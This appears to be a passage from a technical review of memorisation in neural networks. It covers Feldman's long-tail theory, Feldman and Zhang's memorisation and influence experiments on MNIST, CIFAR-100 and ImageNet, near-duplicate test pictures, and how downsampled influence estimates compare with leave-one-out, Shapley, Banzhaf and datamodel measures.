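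There is no such proof for neural networks. Feldman expects coupling in them because the last hidden layer of a network behaves somewhat like both of these classifiers. This is plausible, but the strength of the coupling in a real network has to be measured, and the predicted increase in error from not memorising rare examples is proportional to it.

### Noisy labels and short tails

A model may still need to memorise rare examples when some labels are wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. If the rest of the data gives no information about a singleton's label, the given label is right with probability 0.9, and each alternative has probability of about 0.01. The given label is still by far the best guess. Feldman shows that not fitting a singleton raises the expected error by at least $\tau_1$ times the margin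 between these probabilities, which is about 0.89 here. The learner should fit the wrong labels too, because it can't distinguish them from the correct ones.

As the noise increases, the margin shrinks. If annotators usually mistake a rare breed of dog for a wolf, the given label is no longer the most probable one, and a learner with this information would do better to ignore the label. Memorisation can also be harmful when a mislabelled picture belongs to a large group, because the other members already show the right label.

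In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that current theories group valid but unusual examples with errors. Feldman's model does this deliberately. Usynin and colleagues note that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable at training time. The objection is stronger in practice, where more information is often available. A second annotator could find many of the wrong labels, and the learner would no longer need to memorise those. But the annotator couldn't tell whether a correctly labelled unusual example comes from a group with a frequency of $1/n$ or $0.01/n$, so the main argument for memorisation would still hold.

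The need to memorise rare examples depends on there being enough groups with frequencies near $1/n$. Suppose that 100 large groups supply half of a dataset of 10,000 examples, and 100 million tiny groups supply the other half. About 5,000 examples are singletons, but their groups together make up only 0.0025% of future data, so the learner can ignore them all. Feldman proves more generally that $\tau_1$ is negligible when there is a wide gap between the common and the extremely rare groups, however many singletons there are. At the other extreme, a group with a frequency of $10/n$ appears exactly once only about 0.05% of the time, so a dataset of such groups has almost no singletons.

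An experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a similar dependence on the amount of data. It used a penalty to suppress memorisation while training an image network on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few pictures. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while accuracy on larger classes only sometimes rose. This evidence is indirect, because the theory is about rare groups within a class, and a penalty strong enough to stop memorisation may also interfere with other learning.

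### Remembering whole examples

Memorising a label takes very little information, but some tasks require a model to memorise much more. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that, for these tasks, any learner with close to the best achievable accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the information in its training set, including details irrelevant to the task.

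In one of their tasks, each example is a string of $d$ bits. Each group fixes the values of a small, random selection of positions, and every other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The learner must identify which group a new string belongs to. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and each group fixes 500 positions. Two strings from the same group then match in about 52.5% of positions, compared with 50% for unrelated strings. Over 10,000 bits, this difference is five standard deviations, enough to find the right group among thousands. If the learner kept only 1,000 bits of its training string, the difference would be 1.6 standard deviations, and many wrong groups would match better by chance. A single example doesn't show which 500 bits matter, so the learner has to keep nearly the whole string.

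Brown and colleagues also trained logistic regressions and neural networks on synthetic data of this kind. They recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average by querying the trained models. A model has to memorise singletons because it has too little data about their groups. If it had several examples of a group, it could see which bits always agree and discard the rest.

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how quickly the requirement falls as the number of examples grows. They measure excess memorisation, the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the group. For a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, an accurate learner with $k$ examples must keep on the order of $d/k$ bits, so doubling the examples roughly halves the requirement. For the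 bit strings, the requirement is about $d/4^k$, so each further example cuts it to roughly a quarter. Simple algorithms come close to both limits when $k$ is not too large.

Feldman and colleagues extend the theory beyond singletons. If a dataset has many equally common groups with about ten examples each, it has almost no singletons, and Brown and colleagues' result gives no useful bound. Feldman and colleagues show that a learner can still have to store a large part of the data, because ten examples aren't enough to average out the irrelevant details. When groups differ in frequency, both papers use the formula that Assylbekov and Takhanov corrected. This causes no problem in their main examples, where all groups are equally common, because each group's frequency is then known.

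*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* describes another possible benefit of memorisation. In its mathematical model, a learner that fits all its training data can recover many features it has rarely seen and then handle new combinations of them. This result shows that memorisation can help, but not that every learner without it must do worse.

None of these theorems covers every learning problem. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows how to replace certain memorising algorithms with ones that have comparable generalisation error and don't memorise. In that paper, an algorithm memorises if someone who sees only the model can pick out its training examples from a larger pool. This differs from label memorisation, so the result doesn't contradict Feldman's, but it is a reason to name the task when calling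 memorisation necessary.

### Do ordinary datasets look like this?

There is good evidence for long tails where people have labelled the data finely enough to count how often each kind of example occurs. Feldman points to SUN, a dataset of scene photographs, where a few kinds of object are very common and most are rare. The classes "bus" and "person" show the same pattern when annotators record which parts of the object are visible. Datasets with more than 10,000 narrow categories also tend to have long tails.

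But nobody can directly count the groups in the theory, because they depend on how the network represents pictures. So the 7 points in the Zipf example show how large the effect could be, not how large it is in any real dataset.

The assumption that groups are independent is also unrealistic. Brown and colleagues call it a significant simplification for images and language, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. Real groups share features, so a network trained on many kinds of bird can often recognise an unfamiliar one, which reduces the need to memorise its label.

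The theory also doesn't explain how networks come to memorise. They fit even random labels, where memorisation has no benefit. Feldman suggests that researchers tuned their training methods for test accuracy on long-tailed data and so ended up with methods that fit nearly everything. This explanation is consistent with the history of the field but is hard to test.

If the theory is right, some training examples should be memorised and also have a large influence on particular test examples that resemble them. Feldman and Zhang tested this by searching image datasets for such pairs, which doesn't require identifying any groups.

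## What did the experiments on images find?

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang published the first direct test of the long-tail theory, using the MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. Their networks memorised about a third of the training pictures in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the two more varied datasets. Across all three, they found 2,691 pairs in which a memorised training picture strongly helped networks label a particular test picture. But the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicate photographs, which weakens the support for the theory.

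They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. The MNIST networks used a small version of a design called Inception, and the others were ResNet-50s. With all the training data, the ResNet-50s reached about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 73% on ImageNet. Better training methods existed but took too much computation to repeat thousands of times.

### Deleting the memorised pictures

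About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures (36%) scored above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang included MNIST for contrast, because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. As they expected, memorisation mattered much less there.

Feldman and Zhang tested whether the memorised pictures were useful by deleting every picture above a given score, retraining, and comparing the result with deleting the same number at random. On ImageNet, deleting the 32% of pictures with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. Their explanation is that most randomly chosen pictures are easy, so the network can do without them.

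The difference of 0.8 points is about 400 of the 50,000 test pictures. It may understate the value of the useful memorised pictures, because the deleted set included mislabelled ones, whose removal could raise accuracy, and because the random set also contained about a third of the memorised pictures.

Deleting memorised pictures also doesn't prevent memorisation, because the retrained network can memorise other pictures. In their survey of memorisation, Li and colleagues describe a similar effect in privacy research, where removing the examples most exposed to privacy attacks left previously safe examples exposed. The 3.4 points therefore measure the value of those pictures as training data, not the accuracy a network would lose if it couldn't memorise.

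*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) later repeated the deletion test on text, again comparing it with random deletion, and Li and colleagues count its results as support for the theory. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) compared a deep network with a linear model too simple to memorise rare examples. If the deep network owes part of its advantage to memorising them, deleting the most memorised examples should narrow the gap between the two models. The gap narrowed only slightly. After heavy deletion it was no longer statistically significant, but by then the deletions had also removed examples from the common groups and both models had become much worse.

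### Test pictures that depend on one training picture

The theory also predicts that some memorised pictures strongly help with particular test pictures. The table shows how many such pairs Feldman and Zhang found with their thresholds of 0.25 for memorisation and 0.15 for influence.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test pictures in a pair | Share of the test set | Test pictures with only one training partner |
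|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images (89%) depended strongly on just one training image. This matters because Feldman's argument is about singletons, which a learner can't tell apart from errors.

Part of this pattern comes from how influence is measured. Suppose that any one of three training pictures is enough for a network to label a certain test picture correctly. Each of the three then makes a difference only when the other two are missing, which happens in about 9% of the random subsets. None of them could have an influence above about 0.09, so the test picture would not appear in the table. The search can therefore find test pictures that depend on one or two training pictures, but not those for which any one of three or more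 would be enough.

The number of pairs also depends on the size of the test set, because a memorised picture can only help if the test set contains something like it. If a CIFAR-100 training picture is the only example of a group with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, the chance that the 10,000 test pictures include another member of that group is about 18%. The corresponding chance on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training pictures and 50,000 test pictures, is about 4%. Many useful singletons would therefore have no similar picture in the test set.

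On CIFAR-100, the pairs contained 964 different training pictures, about 5% of those with memorisation scores above 0.25. The other 95% probably include useful pictures without a match, mislabelled pictures, and pictures whose influence is spread across too many test pictures to reach 0.15 on any one. The search doesn't measure how many there are of each.

### Checking the pairs by deletion

Feldman and Zhang checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by training 100 networks on the full training set and 100 with all 964 of the pairs' training pictures removed.

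| Test pictures | Accuracy with the 964 pictures | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in a pair | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 26.8-point fall in accuracy on the affected pictures is about 238 more wrong answers, or 2.38 points of accuracy on the whole test set. The total loss was 2.54 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the affected pictures account for nearly all of it, and accuracy on the other 9,112 test pictures barely changed. This fits the theory well, because memorising a singleton should help with its own group and make little difference elsewhere.

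The conference version of Feldman and Zhang's paper gives the total loss as 2.46 points and compares it to the effect of deleting 11,000 random pictures. Deleting a picture in a pair therefore had, on average, about the same effect as deleting 11 random ones.

This is strong evidence that the estimates are right as a group. The networks were new, so selection bias can't have inflated the fall in accuracy. If most of the pairs had been flukes, accuracy on the 888 test pictures would have fallen little. The size of the fall is also plausible. It was equivalent to 0.23 more wrong answers per pair, and most of the estimates were between 0.15 and 0.4.

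But the check gives little information about any single pair. The loss would be the same whether all 1,015 pairs had a true influence of 0.23 or 790 had an influence of 0.30 and the other 225 had none. The experiment also can't separate the effects of individual training partners for the 114 test pictures that have more than one, because it deleted all of a picture's partners together. Checking the 964 pictures one at a time, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each influence, could take up to 96,400 training runs.

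Feldman and Zhang did not report this check for ImageNet. If the ImageNet pairs have the same average effect, they account for about 0.75 points of accuracy, far less than the 3.4 points lost by deleting the most memorised 32% of training examples. Most of that loss would then come from influences too weak or too widely spread to appear among the pairs.

### Would another run find the same pairs?

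Feldman and Zhang ran two searches on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 networks each, and the resulting lists had about 82% of their pairs in common. Both lists were slightly longer than the list of 1,015 pairs from the search with 4,000 networks, as one would expect from noisier estimates.

Most pairs that appeared on only one list had estimates close to the threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.1, where the lists agreed less, the two runs' estimates for the selected pairs differed by less than 0.015 on average. If the errors are roughly normal, each run's estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.013, half the worst-case value for 2,000 models. Memorisation scores were even more repeatable and showed almost no sign of selection bias.

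The experiments also compared ResNet-50 with three other designs: the smaller ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100. The designs largely agreed on which pictures were memorised and which pairs were strong, so the pairs are not specific to ResNet-50. They disagreed most where their accuracy differed most. All four are convolutional networks trained in nearly the same way, however, so a very different kind of model might not memorise the same pictures. The comparison also used only CIFAR-100. The ImageNet list comes from a single search with 2,000 networks, so its individual pairs are less certain than those on the main CIFAR-100 list.

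### Near-duplicate photographs

Feldman and Zhang also looked at the pictures themselves. They sorted the training pictures by their largest influence and displayed groups at even intervals to avoid picking flattering cases. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the pictures in those pairs looked very similar but usually did not come from the same series.

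Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100's test pictures have a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 3.3% for CIFAR-10. These figures depend on what counts as a near-duplicate, since another group had reported 8% for CIFAR-10. Ten per cent of the CIFAR-100 test set is 1,000 pictures, more than the 888 in Feldman and Zhang's pairs. So the network's predictions for some of these test pictures must not depend strongly on the near-duplicate, presumably because the network can recognise them from other training pictures.

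A near-duplicate pair fits the theory's mathematics as a tiny group with one member in the training set and one in the test set. But the group exists only because the dataset's builders collected the same scene twice and split the pictures at random. New photographs from other sources would rarely match a training picture so closely, so memorising that picture would help little outside the test set.

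A conference reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper raised this objection, arguing that an unusual training picture should hardly ever have a match in the test set, and that the theory seems to work only because near-duplicates ended up in both the training and test sets. The argument is convincing for the pairs above 0.4 but weaker for the others, because matches need not be so unlikely. By the calculation above, about one in five CIFAR-100 singletons from groups with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 would have a match in the test set even without duplicated photographs.

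Near-duplicates can also account for a larger share of the benefit than of the pairs. If 15% of the CIFAR-100 pairs were near-duplicates with an average influence of 0.5, and the other 85% averaged 0.19, the overall average would match the measured loss of 0.23 wrong answers per pair, and the near-duplicates would cause about a third of that loss. The real share is unknown because Feldman and Zhang judged similarity by eye and did not count the near-duplicates among their pairs.

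Barz and Denzler replaced the near-duplicates in the CIFAR test sets with new pictures. Repeating the search on their version of the CIFAR-100 test set would show how many strong pairs remain once the near-duplicates are gone. This would require only new predictions from the existing networks.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of large image networks, notes that ImageNet has near-duplicates too. It tested networks that were trained on one dataset and then adapted to others, and found that accuracy hardly changed when near-duplicates of the original training pictures were removed from the test sets. This suggests that near-duplicates contribute little to overall accuracy in that setting, but they could still make up a large share of the strongest influences, which involve only 3% of the ImageNet test set.

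The conference's meta-review described Feldman and Zhang's paper as "suggestive, but not definitive" on the long-tail hypothesis, and *Datamodels* says the paper offers "some empirical support" for it. Both descriptions are fair, because the experiments show that many test pictures each depend on a single memorised training picture, but not how many of those memorised pictures represent rare groups that would appear again in new data.

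### Rare pictures in new combinations

In later experiments, researchers built their own datasets, which let them control how rare each example was. For *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add three handwritten digits. Small digits were common in their data and large ones were rare, with 77,435 zeros and 774 nines. The nines had high memorisation scores on average, although individual scores were noisy.

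They then varied the number of nines in the training data from 100 to 550 and tested the networks on sums that included an unfamiliar picture of a nine. Test loss fell as the number of nines increased. On its own, this is weak evidence for memorisation, because a network that learns the general shape of a nine would also improve with more examples.

Another of their experiments tests memorisation more directly. They took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared exactly once across about 40,000 training sums. Each test sum contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. They trained some networks with strong weight decay to suppress memorisation.

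The first three networks in the table process each picture separately and then combine the results in different ways. The cross-channel network receives all three pictures at once, stacked like the colour channels of a photograph.

| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Cross-channel | 22.97 | 23.65 |

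The loss is the average squared error, so the sum network was typically off by about 0.4 without weight decay and by 1.7 with it. The cross-channel network was off by almost 5 in both cases, although without weight decay it fitted its training data nearly as well as the others. Memorising the characters therefore helped only the networks that could reuse them in new combinations.

In Feldman and Zhang's pairs, most of the affected test pictures depended on one training picture, and few training pictures helped with more than one or two test pictures. Here, by contrast, each memorised character occurred in 4,500 of the 22,500 test sums. A single rare example can therefore matter much more than its group's frequency suggests when examples can combine.

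These results call for caution because strong weight decay can impair other learning as well as memorisation, although the training loss of the first three networks stayed below 0.06. The test sums also reused the training pictures of the ten characters. The experiment therefore shows that networks can reuse a memorised picture, but it does not show that they can recognise another drawing of the same character, which Feldman's theory depends on. A variant with 100 characters gave the same pattern, with a test loss of 0.07 for the sum network without weight decay and 0.83 with it, but it also reused the training pictures.

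### When the hardest examples do harm

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, found a case where the hardest training examples lowered accuracy. The researchers imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in infrared, using ten wavelength bands that carry chemical information, and in ordinary colour after staining with a common dye. For each kind of image, they trained ResNet-50s to detect tumours and tested them on tissue from other patients, repeating this for 15 random splits of the patients. Test accuracy was 76.4% on the infrared images and 83.9% on the stained tissue, even though the infrared images contain more information.

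To compare memorisation, Oh and colleagues removed the 5% of training pictures that were hardest to learn and retrained the networks. They judged difficulty by signs such as how late in training a network got a picture right and how often it later got it wrong again. The networks for stained tissue had memorised the removed pictures more than the infrared networks had, by 4.9 percentage points. After the removal, test accuracy stayed fairly stable for the stained-tissue networks and rose by 2.36 points for the infrared networks.

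Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the features the networks used. The infrared networks relied almost entirely on the average spectrum of a picture and made little use of shapes and textures. To fit the hard pictures, they seem to have extended this simple rule with patterns that did not hold for new patients. In Feldman's terms, the networks did not store the hard pictures as separate exceptions, so fitting them also changed predictions on other pictures.

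The infrared networks memorised less but had the larger gap between training and test accuracy, 11.2 points against 6.2. For randomly drawn test data, a larger gap means more memorisation on average, but these test pictures came from other patients, so part of the gap comes from differences between patients. A memorisation score doesn't include those differences, because deleting one training picture usually leaves others from the same patient.

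The evidence covers only one type of tissue and one task. The difficulty ranking is a stand-in for memorisation scores, and the networks got many of the hard pictures wrong even when they had trained on them. The 95% interval for the infrared test accuracy extends about 5 points either way, although comparing networks on the same split of patients should reduce that uncertainty.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe a more general way that memorisation can do harm. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a dataset stand on grass. A network can learn to label grass as "cow" and memorise the remaining 5%. Its training loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what a cow looks like, and it fails on new pictures of cows on a beach. Without memorisation, the exceptions would keep the loss high and push the network towards a better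 rule.

This doesn't refute Feldman's argument, which assumes that the rest of the data can't reveal a rare group's label. In the cow example the rest of the data can reveal it, but memorising the exceptions stops the network from finding the rule. Whether memorising an unusual picture is useful therefore depends on what the network would have learned instead. Li and colleagues describe a similar split in networks trained to resist deliberately altered inputs, where memorising some unusual pictures raised accuracy on normal inputs and memorising others lowered accuracy on typical pictures.

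## When does the downsampled value match the leave-one-out value?

Feldman and Zhang describe their estimators as "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences". They found that the estimates are repeatable and that the training pictures in their pairs matter as a group. But they did not compare the estimate for any single picture with the result of deleting only that picture and retraining.

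The two values describe different training sets. On CIFAR-100, leave-one-out (LOO) influence is the effect of adding a picture to the other 49,999. Downsampled influence is the average effect of adding it to a random 34,999 of them. Training more models reduces the noise in the estimate but not the difference between the two values. They match only if the picture's effect is about the same with or without the remaining 30% of the data.

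### Interchangeable examples

Suppose a training set contains $k$ photographs of the same half-hidden bee, and a network labels all of them correctly if it trains on at least one and incorrectly otherwise. Networks trained on a given photograph are always right about it, while networks trained without it are wrong only if the other $k-1$ photographs are missing too.

LOO retraining deletes one photograph and keeps the others, so memorisation is 1 when $k = 1$ and 0 for every larger $k$. In a random 70% subset, each of the others is missing with probability 0.3, so the downsampled memorisation is

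$$0.3^{\,k-1}$$

The downsampled value is 1, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 for photographs in groups of one, two, three and four. It matches the leave-one-out value for a photograph with no substitutes, almost matches it for one with many, and differs most for pairs.

Both members of a pair also pass the memorisation threshold of 0.25. With 4,000 models, an estimate of 0.3 is nearly four standard deviations above the threshold, so noise would rarely push either score below it. Both photographs therefore count as memorised, although deleting either one from the full dataset would change nothing. A pair falls below the threshold only if networks trained on neither photograph sometimes get the label right. If they did so 20% of the time, each photograph would score 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

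The same thing can happen with influence on test pictures, where the threshold is 0.15. If either of two training pictures is enough for the model to classify a test picture correctly, each has a downsampled influence of 0.3 and an LOO influence of 0. In the CIFAR-100 results, 774 of the 888 affected test pictures had only one training partner, so most such cases should be among the other 241 of the 1,015 pairs. The deletion check can't separate the effects of training pictures that share a test picture. For the 774 test pictures with one partner, the fall in accuracy would be close to an average LOO influence, but Feldman and Zhang give only the fall for all 888.

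Downsampling can also make an influence look too small. Suppose a network recognises a test picture only if it trained on two particular pictures. Deleting either one from the full dataset makes the network fail, so each has an LOO influence of 1. In a 70% subset, adding one helps only if the other is present, so the downsampled influence is 0.7. If ten pictures were all necessary, each would have an LOO influence of 1 and a downsampled influence of $0.7^9$, or about 0.04. A milder version of this may be common, because a network may need good general features before it can use a rare picture, and it learns worse features from less data.

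### The average bias

Individual LOO values take too many training runs to compute, but the average bias in memorisation can be calculated from accuracy alone, because average memorisation equals the gap between training and held-out accuracy. The CIFAR-100 networks reach a test accuracy of 72.3% when trained on 70% of the data and about 76% when trained on all of it. If they fit nearly all their training data, average memorisation is about 0.277 in the subsets and 0.240 in the full dataset, so downsampling overstates it by about 0.037, or 15% of the full-dataset value.

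This average also limits how many pictures can have badly wrong estimates. A picture that passes the threshold of 0.25 without any LOO memorisation adds at least 0.25 to the total bias. If no picture's memorisation is understated, at most 0.037 × 50,000 / 0.25 = 7,400 pictures can be like this, or 41% of the 18,099 that passed. The real number is probably lower, because pictures with smaller biases also contribute to the average. Most of the pictures counted as memorised should therefore have some LOO memorisation.

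Smaller subsets increase the bias. *Datamodels* reports the accuracy of a small, fast network on CIFAR-10 at several subset sizes. The table shows the average memorisation that these accuracies imply if the networks fit all their training data.

| Share of the data | Test accuracy | Implied average memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0% | 0.070 |
| 75% | 91.8% | 0.082 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 0.104 |
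| 20% | 81.6% | 0.184 |
| 10% | 71.6% | 0.284 |

Subsets of 75% overstate the average by less than a fifth, while subsets of 10% make it four times too large.

The bias matters little for testing Feldman's theory, because the theory applies to datasets of any size and downsampled memorisation is exactly the average LOO memorisation in random training sets of 35,000 pictures. In a training set of that size, a picture from a pair has a 30% chance of being a singleton, in which case a network has to memorise it. The bias matters more for a claim about one picture, such as that a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 has memorised it.

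### Should duplicates get credit?

Some researchers see the LOO value of zero for duplicates as a flaw. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) fit a curve to a few training points, one of which, A, is close to a test point, B. The curve passes exactly through A, and two neighbouring training points help keep it there. Deleting A and refitting leaves the curve unchanged, so A has no LOO influence on the prediction at B. Yang and colleagues find this counterintuitive and argue that LOO captures only the information unique to an example, not what it shares with others.

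Zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know what deleting A would do. It is misleading for someone who wants to know which data the prediction at B depends on, because A's neighbours can score zero too. It can also mislead someone cleaning a dataset, because deleting every example with an LOO influence of zero would remove both copies of a useful pair, and the network would lose what it learned from them.

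Predictions often depend on groups of training examples. In *Datamodels*, the researchers looked for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal would make networks misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test picture. They estimated that removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training pictures was enough for about half of 300 test pictures. The estimate was below 40 for only a fifth of the 300. Many pictures in these sets may have almost no LOO influence.

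Downsampling gives such pictures partial credit, which helps explain a prediction but biases the predicted effect of a deletion. Yang and colleagues instead assign credit by keeping all the inputs, starting from uninformative labels, gradually changing these into the real ones, and adding up each example's effect on the test loss along the way. The effects of all the examples then sum to the difference in test loss between the trained model and the uninformed one. The result depends on the choice of starting labels. Like influence functions, the method also relies on gradients and curvature and assumes that the model has converged, in this case at each step.

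### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Game theorists met the same problem when they asked how to divide a payoff among people who produced it together. In *Data Banzhaf*, the players are training examples and the payoff is the performance of a model trained on them. The paper studies a family of measures that can all be written as weighted averages of downsampled influences:

$$\phi(z_i) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} p_m\, \text{infl}_m(z_i, z), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{n} p_m = 1$$

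The weight $p_m$ determines how much training sets of size $m$ count. LOO influence puts all the weight on $m = n$, and Feldman and Zhang's measure puts it all on $m = 0.7n$. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, $1/n$. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, and since most subsets contain about half of the examples, nearly all of the weight falls on sizes close to $n/2$. For 50,000 examples, more than 99% of it is on sizes within 350 of 25,000.

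The table applies these measures to the interchangeable photographs.

| Photographs in the group | LOO | 90% subsets | 70% subsets | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

For subsets with a fraction $q$ of the data, each photograph's value is $(1-q)^{k-1}$. Averaging this over $q$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/k$, the Shapley value. Only the Shapley value always divides a total credit of exactly 1 among the photographs, which makes it attractive for paying data owners.

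Feldman and Zhang say their measure at $m = n/2$ is closely related to the Shapley value, which they describe as an example's average effect over uniformly random subsets. That description fits the Banzhaf value instead. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for pairs but differ fifty-fold for a group of ten.

The Shapley value is also harder to estimate from shared models. If one trains models on subsets of many sizes, all equally likely, the models that saw a given example trained on two thirds of the data on average, and the others on one third. Pooling the sizes gives the wrong answer because the difference between the two groups would mostly reflect the amount of data. One has to compare the models separately at each size and then average the results.

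In *Data Banzhaf*, Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia argue for the Banzhaf value mainly on the grounds that training noise affects it less than leave-one-out or Shapley values. They valued 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, five of them mislabelled, by their effect on a network's accuracy on held-out data. They repeated this five times with different seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

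Wang and Jia also define a safety margin, the amount of noise in the performance scores that a measure can always tolerate without reversing the order of two clearly different examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin in the family. With ten training examples, its margin is 16 times that of LOO, compared with about 6 times for the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value's advantage over LOO grows exponentially with the number of examples, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the margin refers to the total noise over all possible subsets, which grows at the same rate if every score is equally noisy.

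The stability comes from averaging over many models, while an LOO value is the difference between only two performance scores. The experiment therefore shows, like K and Søgaard's, that LOO values from few runs are unreliable. It doesn't show that the Banzhaf value is closer to noise-free LOO influence.

For some practical tasks, that may not matter. In each of 13 datasets, Wang and Jia mislabeled a random 10% of the training examples, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values. About 10% of random flags would be correct. On CIFAR-10, 9% of the flags based on LOO values were correct, compared with 22% for Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values did better than LOO values on 12 of the 13 datasets, and Shapley values did best on three.

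### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a network's output on one test picture from the list of training pictures it saw. The version in *Datamodels* is linear:

$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $S$ is the training subset and $\theta_i$ is the weight of training picture $i$. The researchers chose the weights to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to zero. For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and more on subsets of other sizes.

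They also proved that datamodel weights equal Feldman and Zhang's downsampling estimates up to a constant factor when each model trains on a random half of the data, the regression has no penalty, and the number of models is unlimited. One can therefore read each estimate as a coefficient in a linear prediction of whether a network gets the test picture right.

The penalty improves predictions when the number of models is limited. With 100,000 models, sums of downsampling estimates had a rank correlation of 0.213 with the margins of new networks, while datamodels reached 0.320. Most training pictures have almost no effect on a given test picture, so the penalty removes noise that would otherwise add up by setting their weights to zero.

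The researchers also compared datamodels for different subset sizes. For one CIFAR-10 test picture, datamodels trained on 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that those trained on 50% subsets missed. This may be because, by the formula for interchangeable pictures, each of ten near-duplicates has a value of $0.5^9$, or 0.002, in 50% subsets, but $0.9^9$, or 0.39, in 10% subsets. For some other test pictures, datamodels from larger subsets identified matches that those from smaller subsets missed.

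A simulation in *Datamodels* shows the same pattern. It used 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, some present in a tenth of the points and others in up to half. The researchers predicted how a linear regression would change if they removed every point with a given feature. Large subsets gave the best predictions for rare features, and small subsets gave the best predictions for common ones. The best subset size therefore depends on the purpose, and a large one suits a search for singletons.

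### Held-out accuracy at different sizes

Varying the subset size can also show which downsampled values to distrust. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, trained 2,000 networks at each of several subset sizes from 10% to 90% of a dataset. For each picture, they recorded how often the networks that had not seen it labelled it correctly. They call this rate, plotted against subset size, a consistency profile, and its average over all sizes the consistency score, or C-score. A picture with a high score is easy and resembles many others in its class, so high scores correspond to low memorisation. At a single subset size, the score is the second term in the downsampling estimate. Feldman and Zhang note that memorisation is typically one minus this term, because networks fit nearly everything they train on.

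Suppose two pictures each have a memorisation score of 0.3 in 70% subsets. One belongs to an interchangeable pair, while the other is ambiguous, and 30% of the networks trained without it get it wrong, however much other data they have. In 90% subsets, the score of the picture from the pair drops to 0.1, while the ambiguous picture stays at 0.3. Extrapolating to 100% gives the LOO values, 0 and 0.3. With 2,000 networks trained on 90% subsets, about 200 lack a given picture, so the standard deviation of its score is at most about 0.035, small enough to tell the two pictures apart. Jiang and colleagues did not use their profiles to estimate LOO values, but doing so would correct much of the bias with little computation.

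In their experiments, networks usually labelled the most regular CIFAR pictures correctly even when trained on small subsets, and rarely labelled the least regular ones correctly even with 90% of the data. The downsampled value should therefore be close to the LOO value for both groups.

The networks classified some ambiguous pictures less accurately when trained on more data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who learn the regular past tense and start saying "goed" instead of "went". As the training set grows, the networks learn the general pattern better and apply it more firmly to the exceptions. For these pictures, LOO memorisation is higher than the downsampled value, so on real data the downsampled value can be biased in either direction.

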